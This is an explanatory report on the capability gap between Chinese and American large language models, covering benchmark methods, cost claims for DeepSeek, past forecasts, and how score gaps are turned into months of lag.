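# Chinese and American large language models: how far apart they are and whether China is on pace to lead in transformative AI

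## What is being compared, and what would it mean for China to lead?

Large language models are AI programs that read and write text and computer code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them, and companies in the United States and China build the most capable ones. Chinese developers drew little notice abroad until January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model and US technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value (Gul 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). Since then, analysts, officials and company heads have argued about how far behind China is, whether it is catching up, and whether it could be the first to build AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Much of the disagreement comes from people using "leading" to mean different things.

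### How developers make, test and release a model

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes two main stages of training. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge by feeding it an immense range of material, mostly from the internet, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers make the model good at particular work by training it on example answers and rewarding it for outputs that people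 prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct sum or code that runs. They also train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which takes more computing power at each use and helps most on hard problems.

Post-training used about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and is projected to use 55 percent by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67 percent to 7, according to estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. These are an outsider's estimates, but the trend agrees with what Bengio and colleagues report about where recent gains come from. A model can now improve a great deal without a new pre-training run. Developers can also improve a model through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model, such as a rival's.

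Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on one benchmark or a blend of several. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that scores tend to overstate how useful a system is because tests leave out much of the messiness of real work. The choice of test also matters. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which the best Chinese model scored 47 points and the best American one 65. These two gaps can't be compared to show a trend, because new American models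 had come out in between and the index had recently changed its methods.

Models also differ in how people can access them. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run or modify the model on their own machines. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or the developer's partners. The press often calls open-weight models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of their developers withhold the training data and the training process. It adds that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never recall them after release.

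Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes that most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed. But Google and OpenAI publish the weights of some smaller models, and Alibaba doesn't always publish the weights of its best ones. It promised in August 2026 to publish the weights of its top Qwen3.8 model, then in November offered the successor only by subscription, according to OhmyNews' Korean report *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. An estimate of how far open models trail closed ones is therefore not an estimate of how far China trails the United States. Tom's Hardware conflates the two, starting from Mozilla's figure for open-weight models and ending with a forecast for Chinese labs.

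### Who builds them

| Developer | Main models | Background |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| OpenAI | GPT | AI company, maker of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Claude | AI company |
| Google | Gemini | Search and advertising |
| Meta | Llama, an earlier open-weight series | Owner of Facebook and Instagram |
| xAI | Grok | Elon Musk's AI company |
| **China** | | |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V and R series | Began as a side project at a hedge fund |
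| Alibaba | Qwen | Online retail and cloud computing |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | AI start-up |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | GLM | Spun out of Tsinghua University |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Owner of TikTok |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | AI start-up |
| Xiaomi | MiMo | Phones and consumer electronics |

The Chinese list could be much longer. Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models, including Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the food-delivery company Meituan, whereas the American contest at the top is largely between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He calls DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai minor players. That may be fair about their size, but these three made China's strongest models for much of 2026. In April, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) judged in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that DeepSeek's V4 was narrowly ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and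 Z.ai's GLM 5.1. By late November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-ranked Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index.

"China's best model" refers to different companies in different months, so a comparison between countries compares the highest capability any Chinese developer has reached with the highest any American developer has reached. The frontier is the higher of the two. Outsiders can test only what companies release, so most comparisons are of the public frontier, though it is not always clear what counts as public. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists two Anthropic releases of 9 November built on the same underlying model: Claude Fable 5.2 for general customers, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards, for organisations that pass a verification programme. Google, OpenAI and Alibaba all released new top models within the next nine days, so a ranking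 printed at the start of that month was out of date before the end of it.

### What counts as transformative AI

The term comes from philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used it for AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a longer definition that a system can meet in any of three ways:

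- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or over half of all wages, for about what human workers cost.
- It could itself be the driver, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Readers kept taking "transformative AI" to mean something smaller than intended. His colleague Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blamed talk of a "4th industrial revolution" and charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history to show how large a change the term implied. On those measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than any produced by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. AI that made office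 workers a fifth more productive would be a major economic event but would fall well short of being transformative in this sense.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. It is defined by its abilities, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects. Karnofsky would count a system as transformative if it greatly sped up technology by reading the scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, even if it failed at many things people find easy. An AGI could also be so expensive to run that it changed little. Experts disagree about what counts as AGI, which makes it harder to use as a finish line. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) found that some experts considered that year's language models to be AGI, while others expected machines to broadly outperform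 humans within about a decade.

Transformative AI also has no precise threshold. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared earlier definitions and found it far from obvious what change on the scale of the industrial revolution would amount to. The criticism is sound, and it means that no benchmark measures how close a country is to transformative AI. Scores in coding, mathematics and science serve as a proxy, on the assumption that whoever has the more capable general models is also closer to transformative ones. That assumption is reasonable if the transformation comes through research or ordinary jobs, but weaker if it comes through surveillance or weapons, where a country might achieve very large effects without the best models.

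A transition of this size would also spread over years and across borders, so "getting there first" here means that a country's developers are the first to build the AI that causes the transition, wherever its effects appear first.

### Four things "leading" can mean

The claim that China is winning in AI could mean that a Chinese company has the best model today, that Chinese models are improving faster than American ones, that a Chinese developer will reach transformative AI first, or that China will gain the most from AI by using it widely. Any of these could be true while the rest are false.

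The CFR fellows did not disagree about any fact concerning DeepSeek V4, but they judged it by different meanings of "lead." All three agreed that the model trailed the American frontier, and two of them put the American lead at about seven months. McGuire concluded that the lead was holding and that American export controls on chips were working. Michael Horowitz called the performance gap "the wrong question" and asked which country was winning the race to adopt AI, where cheap, open, second-best models matter a great deal.

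Several analysts object to the idea of a single race. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count five: races over AGI, national security, the economy and the world's technology infrastructure, and a "race to the bottom" on safety that both countries should want to avoid. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) contrasts a sprint to AGI with a marathon of diffusion, meaning the spread of AI through an economy. Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want AI as a general-purpose technology for industry, medicine and government services. He also said that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about building AGI. A country's companies could develop transformative AI even if its government had not made that a goal.

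Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks commentators have confused wide use of a country's models with its chances of reaching transformative AI first. She says they lump the frontier gap together with AI's inputs, such as talent, electricity and data, and its outputs, such as sales and downloads, and then take a Chinese strength in any of these as a sign that China is about to catch up. She is right that downloads don't measure capability. Wide use can still help development if it earns money for chips and researchers, but Chan thinks the closed American models have the advantage there, since they bring in far more direct revenue.

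People care about who is first mainly because of a belief common in Washington that the first country to reach AGI will gain a lasting, perhaps permanent, strategic advantage. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes and questions this belief. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese labs would probably follow close behind, so unless the advantage were decisive at once, the United States might hold no monopoly, just as it could not keep one on the atomic bomb. The question here is whether a Chinese developer will be first to build transformative AI, which is separate from the dispute over how much being first would matter. Today's best models and their pace of improvement are the main evidence, and wide use is weaker evidence.

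### Level, rate and time remaining

Which country reaches transformative AI first depends on how fast each is improving as well as on which is ahead today. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on an invented capability scale, the best Chinese model scores 90, and American models gain 10 points a year. If Chinese models also gain 10 points a year, China stays one year behind. If they gain 14, the gap shrinks by 4 points a year and closes after two and a half years, when both countries' best models score 125.

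Who reaches transformative AI first then depends on where on the scale it lies:

| Chinese gain per year | Score needed | United States arrives after | China arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 120 | 24 months | 36 months |
| 10 points | 130 | 36 months | 48 months |
| 14 points | 120 | 24 months | 26 months |
| 14 points | 130 | 36 months | 34 months |

With the faster Chinese pace, the United States still gets there first if the required score is 120, but China does if it is 130. At steady rates, the follower gets there first only if the leader needs more time to finish than the gap divided by the difference in yearly gains, which here is 10 ÷ 4, or two and a half years. The claim that China is "on pace to lead" therefore depends on current levels, rates of progress and the time remaining.

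The percentage gap can also fall to a record low without China catching up at all. In the example, when both countries gain 10 points a year, China stays one year behind, but the gap shrinks from 10 percent of the American score today to 7.7 percent after three years and 5 percent after ten.

In practice, the rates of progress change. In April McGuire suggested that the American lead might be widening, because American companies were using AI to speed up development of their next models. The time remaining is even harder to estimate. In 2016 Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that some people now expect "recursive self-improvement", the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor on its own, as early as the summer of 2027. That could bring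 transformative AI much closer, though it would not be transformative AI in itself. On the invented scale, if the United States were one year from the goal, China would have to gain more than 20 points in that year to arrive first, more than double the American pace. If the United States were ten years away, China would need to gain only a little more than 11 points a year.

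## Why was China thought unlikely to get there first, and how has that argument held up?

In 2024 people judged China's chances mostly by rankings and the obstacles its developers faced, and much less by rates of progress. California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models, and some opponents warned that it would let China overtake the United States. Sceptics replied that China was in no position to do so.

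### The case in 2024

The sceptics started from the claim that the 20 best models on public benchmarks all came from outside China. Chinese developers might have had something better that they had not released, but nobody could check. The makers of Wu Dao 2.0, for example, had published neither the model nor a paper on how it performed. The sceptics then listed four things that would hold China back:

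- **Data:** much less text exists online in Chinese than in English, and many foreign sources restrict users in China.
- **Chips:** US export controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of the country.
- **Talent:** many of the strongest Chinese researchers worked abroad, mostly in the United States.
- **Censorship:** companies needed the internet regulator's approval before releasing a model, and political limits narrowed what they could train on.

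They concluded that China was not on pace to build transformative AI before the United States, but said this could change if the Communist Party felt threatened enough. It could then loosen its ideological controls, pay for a domestic chip industry, and build power stations and data centres faster than the United States can.

*The AGI race between the US and China doesn't exist*, also written before DeepSeek became famous, made a shorter version of the case, arguing that China lacked the chips and that its government had no interest in reaching AGI by scaling up language models. A commenter objected that China had built 162 of the world's 500 largest supercomputers despite being a decade behind in chipmaking, because it could make up for lower quality with quantity. DeepSeek later worked around the shortage differently, by getting more out of a fairly small number of chips.

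### From a ranking to an order of arrival

The claim about the top 20 was doubtful even then, because rankings disagreed. *Chatbot Arena* describes a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and these votes determine the models' ranks. In mid-2024 Yi-Large-Preview, a closed model from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, was ninth on the Arena. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2-72B-Instruct was 21st, level with a small Google model. *AI expert Kai-Fu Lee's new large model surpasses GPT-4* (2024), from the state broadcaster CGTN, repeated a claim by 01.AI's founder that Yi-Large was third on another ranking, AlpacaEval 2.0, behind two OpenAI models.

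The rankings also depended on the language of the test. *Unveiling the Competitive Dynamics* (Jiang, Li and Liu, 2024) tested 16 models in English and 14 in Chinese, using human judges for open questions and answer keys for exam questions. In English, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo came first with 82.9 points, and the best Chinese model, Baidu's Ernie-Bot 4, came fifth with 73.3. In Chinese, Ernie-Bot 4 came first with 74.6 points to GPT-4 Turbo's 73.7, but Claude 2 and Gemini Pro were left out because they were hard to access from China. Safety made up 27 percent of the total score, which is why Meta's Llama 2 finished above GPT-4 in English despite scoring lower on both language and knowledge.

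Even if every list had agreed, a ranking doesn't show how far apart the models are. The 21st model may trail the first by a month or by three years. Rankings also led some people to overestimate China. In *Andrew Burns's Shortform*, Burns gave a 60 percent chance that a Chinese model would lead the Arena by the end of the year, partly because Yi-Large had placed in the top ten. In October, TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024) reported that 01.AI's next model had reached sixth place. The five-month gap in the title was the founder's own estimate. American models stayed on top, although their lead over the best Chinese model fell from 103 points in January 2024 to 23 in February 2025, according to Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*.

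It was also hard to tell which companies to watch. *Towards an understanding of the Chinese AI scene* points out that a mid-2024 overview named 01.AI and four other start-ups but did not mention DeepSeek.

To get from "American models rank highest today" to "an American developer will get there first", the sceptics needed several more premises:

- The tests measure abilities that matter for transformative AI. Arena votes measure which answers people prefer, which is only loosely related.
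- The models that companies have released are a fair guide to the best ones each country has.
- Chinese developers will not improve faster than American ones for long enough to close the gap before somebody reaches the goal.
- The obstacles hold back the best single Chinese model, and not only the number of models China can build or the number of users it can serve.

The four obstacles were meant to establish the third premise, but an obstacle can explain why a country is behind without showing that it will stay equally far behind. Many of these obstacles already existed while Chinese models were gaining on American ones in the Arena rankings.

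In November 2024, the essayist Gwern offered a better reason in *The State of Chinese AI*, as part of what he called an extreme bear case that he did not hold too strongly. He thought China probably had hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips, but scattered among many owners in lots of a dozen or a thousand. Training a frontier model takes a single owner with a large, well-integrated data centre that can run for three months or more. Companies without such a data centre compete on price with small models, earn almost nothing, and copy what has already worked elsewhere because that is safer than trying something new. Founders and investors also had political and financial reasons to be cautious.

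Gwern expected Chinese developers to match every achievement, but only after the frontier had moved on, so they would always be "just 6 months behind". He expected this to continue even if the United States lifted its sanctions, and thought catching up might get harder as training runs grew. This is an argument about rates of progress, which the sceptics' case had lacked. He also gave readers questions for checking it 6, 12 and 18 months later.

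### DeepSeek V3 and R1

The first serious test came within weeks, when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and then R1 on 20 January 2025. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which saves a great deal of computing by using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each piece of text. R1 is the same size, but further training made it better at working through problems step by step. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, puts R1's reasoning on a par with that of OpenAI's o1, then among the best models anyone could use. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a permissive licence.

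Technology stocks then fell, and Nvidia alone lost $593 billion in market value, the largest such loss in US history, according to *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a report by the security research company Recorded Future. Headlines called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that surprised Americans in 1957. The report instead compares it to the "missile gap" of the same period, when bad data led American leaders to worry about Soviet missiles until satellites provided better information in 1961.

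R1 did come close to the frontier, but only briefly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. R1 scores 139.3 and OpenAI's o3-mini, released eleven days later, scores 141.0, with overlapping margins of error. OpenAI's larger o3 scores 146.8. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 but had announced it in December 2024, a month before R1 came out.

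*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collected predictions from well-known people in the AI safety community and accused them of all underestimating China and never admitting it. It included Connor Leahy's remark that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk. Leahy replied that he had said this two years earlier, when only American companies were driving a race, and that things had since got worse. Other commenters argued that V3 and R1 had not advanced the frontier, though they might have lowered the cost of getting near it. They added that China was still short of chips and that everyone had presumably expected it to be a fast follower. The fall in Nvidia's share price after R1's release suggests that investors, at least, had not expected this.

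The two sides were partly defending different claims. Predictions that China would be too far behind to matter had failed, as the accuser said. But R1 matched an existing American model, so its release did not disprove the prediction that an American company would be the first to develop something new.

### What the $6 million paid for

Much of the shock came from R1's supposed price. Reports that DeepSeek had built a frontier model for about $6 million trace back to the company's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which gives this calculation (a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour):

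| Stage of training V3 | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rent for Nvidia's H800, a chip adapted to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek disclosed that the total left out its earlier research and the trial runs it had used to choose the model's design, methods and data. The total also excludes salaries, and it reflects the assumed rent rather than what the company paid for its 2,048 chips. It covers V3 but not the further training that produced R1.

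The figure is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used V3's size and the amount of training text to estimate that training took about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. It concludes that V3 is consistent with earlier scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's size and training data to the computing it needs.

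Trial runs can easily use more computing time than the parts of training that developers report. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an American open model with 32 billion parameters, calls single dollar figures unrepresentative and reports elapsed time instead. To choose one setting for one stage of post-training, the team ran four versions of the model on 256 chips each for 36 hours. That comes to about 37,000 GPU hours, more than seven times what DeepSeek counted for all of V3's post-training.

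Comparisons with American costs were often unfair. *LLMs4All* compares V3's $5.6 million with an estimated $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4, but GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier, and the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls as methods and chips improve. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, is a closer match. Epoch scores it at 139.6, almost the same as R1. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that training it took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour. OpenAI had better chips and several more months of published research to draw on, including DeepSeek's. Still, the comparison suggests that American companies could also produce a model this capable with a final training run costing a few million dollars.

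The low cost did weaken the 2024 argument, though. If a competitive training run needs only about 2,000 chips for two months, a national chip shortage will not necessarily prevent it.

### Two forecasts from 2025

Lennart Heim, who led work on compute at the think tank RAND, used this point about chips to forecast in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (29 April 2025) that China would likely match US model capabilities that year. He compared computing power to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still make a flagship product, but it makes fewer products at higher cost and has less room to experiment. American companies used only a fraction of their computing power to train their frontier models, so a Chinese company with far less in total might still have enough to train one.

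He meant that individual Chinese models would match American ones on benchmarks and in model rankings. He expected this parity to be temporary and thought it mattered less than the American advantage in total computing power, which would let the United States use AI much more widely.

Epoch's scores at the end of 2025 allow a check. This table compares the best model each country had released by three dates:

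| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2025, Heim's forecast | o3, 146.8 | Qwen3-235B, 139.4 | 7.4 |
| 25 July 2025 | Grok 4, 147.4 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 145.3 | 2.2 |
| 31 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | 8.7 |

In late July Heim's forecast looked good, because Alibaba's new model scored within the margin of error of xAI's Grok 4. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150.0, and Google followed with Gemini 3 Pro in November, while the best Chinese score hardly moved for five months. By the end of the year the gap was a little wider than when Heim wrote. The best Chinese models had not quite matched the score of o3, which was already out when he made the forecast.

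These scores are estimates. The range for Qwen3-Max (139.8 to 153.2) is wide enough to overlap with Gemini 3 Pro's (151.5 to 159.4), but Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which has almost the same score as Qwen3-Max, has a range of 142.8 to 147.0, well below Gemini's. Heim did not name a particular test, and Chinese models may have caught up on some individual benchmarks, but his forecast was wrong on a broad measure of capability. His explanation of how China could keep producing competitive models with far fewer chips has held up better than the date he predicted.

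Recorded Future judged on 8 May 2025 that China was unlikely to "sustainably surpass" the United States in AI by 2030, the year by which the Chinese government wants to lead the world in the field. The company compared the two countries' funding, regulation, talent, spread of AI, model performance and computing power, and found China either behind or not clearly ahead on each. It allowed that Chinese models might be better at times or in some sectors.

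This forecast is much harder to prove wrong. A Chinese model could top every leaderboard for a month in 2027 without refuting it, and nobody can settle it before 2030. It has held so far. Epoch found at the end of 2025 that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and American models still led the Artificial Analysis index in late November 2026.

At the time of its forecast, Recorded Future put China three to six months behind, based on Arena-style rankings, and thought the lag was shrinking. Epoch estimates that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. On Epoch's index, the gap in points kept shrinking for two and a half months after the forecast, then grew again.

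### Which premises failed and which survived

The premise that no Chinese model ranked near the top was doubtful in 2024 and clearly false a year later. At the end of 2025, the best models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek were within a point of each other on Epoch's index. All three scored higher than Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released as its flagship that August.

The four obstacles that sceptics cited were mostly real, and all of them could still slow China down, but they did not stop it from producing a competitive model. DeepSeek matched o1 despite scarce chips and censorship. Recorded Future thought that Chinese regulation slowed down products meant for the public while leaving frontier research largely alone. Recorded Future still gave the United States the advantage in data and talent, but judged that the lead in talent was becoming less important.

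The warning against counting models that nobody can test is still sensible. It now matters less for judging China's best public models, because several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, which lets outsiders test the models.

Gwern's view that China keeps catching up with the last achievement but never draws level has held up best. He proposed asking 18 months later, in May 2026, whether people were using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was undeniably better than any Western one. The answer was no, since the Council on Foreign Relations fellows had agreed in April that DeepSeek's V4 trailed the American frontier. The answer to his question for May 2025 fits his view less well. That question was where the latest research result that everyone was rushing to imitate had come from, and in the months after R1 a fair answer was China.

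The sceptics made an exception for national mobilisation, which China has not yet tried. In January 2025 Bank of China announced at least one trillion yuan ($138 billion) of support for the AI industry over five years, and in March the government's planning agency announced a fund that would try to raise the same amount for AI and other new technologies. These sums are very large, but they are spread across whole industries. The sceptics had in mind a crash programme to reach AGI, in which the state would also relax its censorship and commit large amounts of chips and electricity.

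## How can a gap between models be expressed in months?

At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 8.7 points higher than Alibaba's Qwen3-Max on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To turn a gap like this into months, an analyst puts all the models on one scale and then looks up when American models first reached the Chinese model's score. Both steps involve choices that can greatly change the answer. One analyst got lags ranging from 1.2 to 6.1 months for a single Chinese model released in July 2026.

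### Item response theory

Averaging benchmark scores doesn't give a usable scale, because different models are tested on different benchmarks. Once the best models get nearly every question right, testers move on to harder benchmarks and don't always run older models on them. A score of 60 percent on a hard benchmark may reflect more ability than 90 percent on an easy one.

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, is used to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. AI researchers apply it by treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions.

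The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as CAISI, uses the simplest version. In its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is then

σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance of solving the task, and that chance rises as ability increases relative to difficulty.

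CAISI's formula is easier to follow in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 90 percent chance of success means odds of 9 to 1. The odds equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so the task's difficulty, δⱼ, cancels out when one model's odds on a task are divided by another's. If one model has three times the odds of another on an easy task, it also has three times the odds on a hard one.

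Researchers can compare two models that never took the same test by using a third model that took both. Suppose model A solves 90 percent of an easy test and model B solves 70 percent. Model C takes only a harder test and solves 60 percent of it, while B solves 30 percent. If all the tasks within each test are equally hard, A has 3.9 times B's odds on the easy test (9 against 2.33) and C has 3.5 times B's odds on the hard one (1.5 against 0.43), so A comes out very slightly ahead of C.

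With many models and tasks, a computer searches for the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five subject areas, from mathematics to cybersecurity, and to the benchmarks within each area. This choice of weights means human judgement still affects the result.

### What 460 points means

CAISI stretches its scale so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, the same convention that chess ratings follow. In the V4 Pro evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and V4 Pro scores 800. The gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5 has 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's odds on any given task:

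| GPT-5.5's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's odds | V4 Pro's odds | V4 Pro's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 7.0 | 88% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.64 | 39% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.07 | 7% |

The same 460-point gap produces a difference of 11 percentage points on the easiest of these tasks and 51 on the middle one. Two models can therefore score almost the same on an easy benchmark even if one is much more capable.

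These figures apply to single tasks. Gaps on whole benchmarks are usually smaller, because a benchmark also includes tasks that both models nearly always solve or both nearly always fail. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro scored 44 percent, an odds ratio of about 4.5.

### How Epoch builds its index

CAISI's formula assumes that extra ability helps equally on every kind of task. Epoch drops that assumption. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and it works with each model's total score on a benchmark, not with its answers to single questions. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, model m has a capability C, benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

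σ(α_b[C_m − D_b])

A benchmark's slope measures how sharply it separates models of similar capability. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59 and 72 percent. Those ten points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. The effect of an ECI point on the odds therefore depends on the benchmark, whereas a CAISI point always changes the odds by the same factor.

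According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index includes 41 benchmarks. A model needs at least four results between 10 and 90 percent to get a score, since results near the extremes are weak evidence of how good it is. Epoch estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, and publishes the average for each model with a 90 percent range. The method doesn't use release dates, developers or computing power, so it doesn't force newer or more expensive models to score higher.

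The ECI's units are arbitrary. If Epoch added 50 to every capability and difficulty score, the formula would predict the same benchmark scores. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Saying that one model is 5 percent better than another on the ECI is meaningless, because the percentage would be different if Epoch had picked other numbers.

Scores also change after a model's release. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI refits the whole index with each new result, which can shift the scores of models whose own results haven't changed. Qwen3-Max fell from 145.3 points at the end of 2025 to 143.8 in the data of 1 September 2026, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1. The gap between them grew by about half a point although neither model had changed, so comparisons should use scores from a single edition of the index.

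### From points to months

The lag is the time since the leading country first had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. In the invented example from the first section, China trails by 10 points and its lag is 12 months. Its forward-looking gap depends on how fast Chinese models improve from now on, and would be about 8.6 months if they gain 14 points a year or two years if they gain 5.

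The lag is measured from past scores and is only as accurate as they are, whereas the forward-looking gap is a forecast. Most published figures are lags. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated both in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and estimated that Chinese models will match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after its release in April 2026.

Working out a lag would be simple if models improved a little every day. In practice, developers release a new one every few weeks or months, and an American model rarely has exactly the same score as the Chinese model in question. Analysts get around this in three ways:

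- **Nearest models.** Find the last American record-holder that scored below the Chinese model and the first that scored above it. The time since each one's release gives an upper and a lower limit for the lag.
- **Interpolation.** Assume steady progress between those two releases. If the Chinese score lies halfway between the two American scores, use the date halfway between them.
- **Trend lines.** Draw a straight line through each country's record-setting models and measure how far apart in time the lines are.

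Only the nearest-models method works without equal spacing on the scale. It needs only the correct order of the models, so stretching the scale without changing that order gives the same dates. This is an advantage because *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that neither the ECI nor other popular measures have units of consistent size. If so, the step from 150 to 151 may not represent the same difference in capability as the step from 130 to 131, and straight lines through the scores may mislead.

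Trend lines are also less sensitive to the timing of individual releases, and they show whether a gap is growing or shrinking. scaling01 prefers them for these reasons but concedes that they can hide a break from the trend. If a Chinese developer made a sudden leap, a line fitted mostly to older Chinese models would make China look further behind than it was.

Analysts also differ over which lag to record. *How far behind are open models* takes every capability level that a new open-weight model reaches and measures the lag from the date a closed model first reached it. It lists a gap of about ten months for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 because K2.5 was the first open model to pass a level that closed models had passed ten months earlier. K2.5 also went well beyond that level, so it was less than ten months behind the frontier when it was released.

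### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. People began asking whether China had caught up.

scaling01 calculated K3's lag on that index and on the ECI. Epoch had not yet published a score for K3, so the ECI figure is a preliminary estimate of 155.5, based on Epoch's first test results and some of Moonshot's own.

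| Method | Lag on Artificial Analysis index | Lag on preliminary ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest American model above | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |
| Nearest American model below | 1.6 months | 5.3 months |
| Interpolation | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

The limits in the first two rows are the times between releases. K3 came out 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5 and 49 days after its Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 1.2 and 1.6 months. On the ECI, K3 scored between GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, and GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February.

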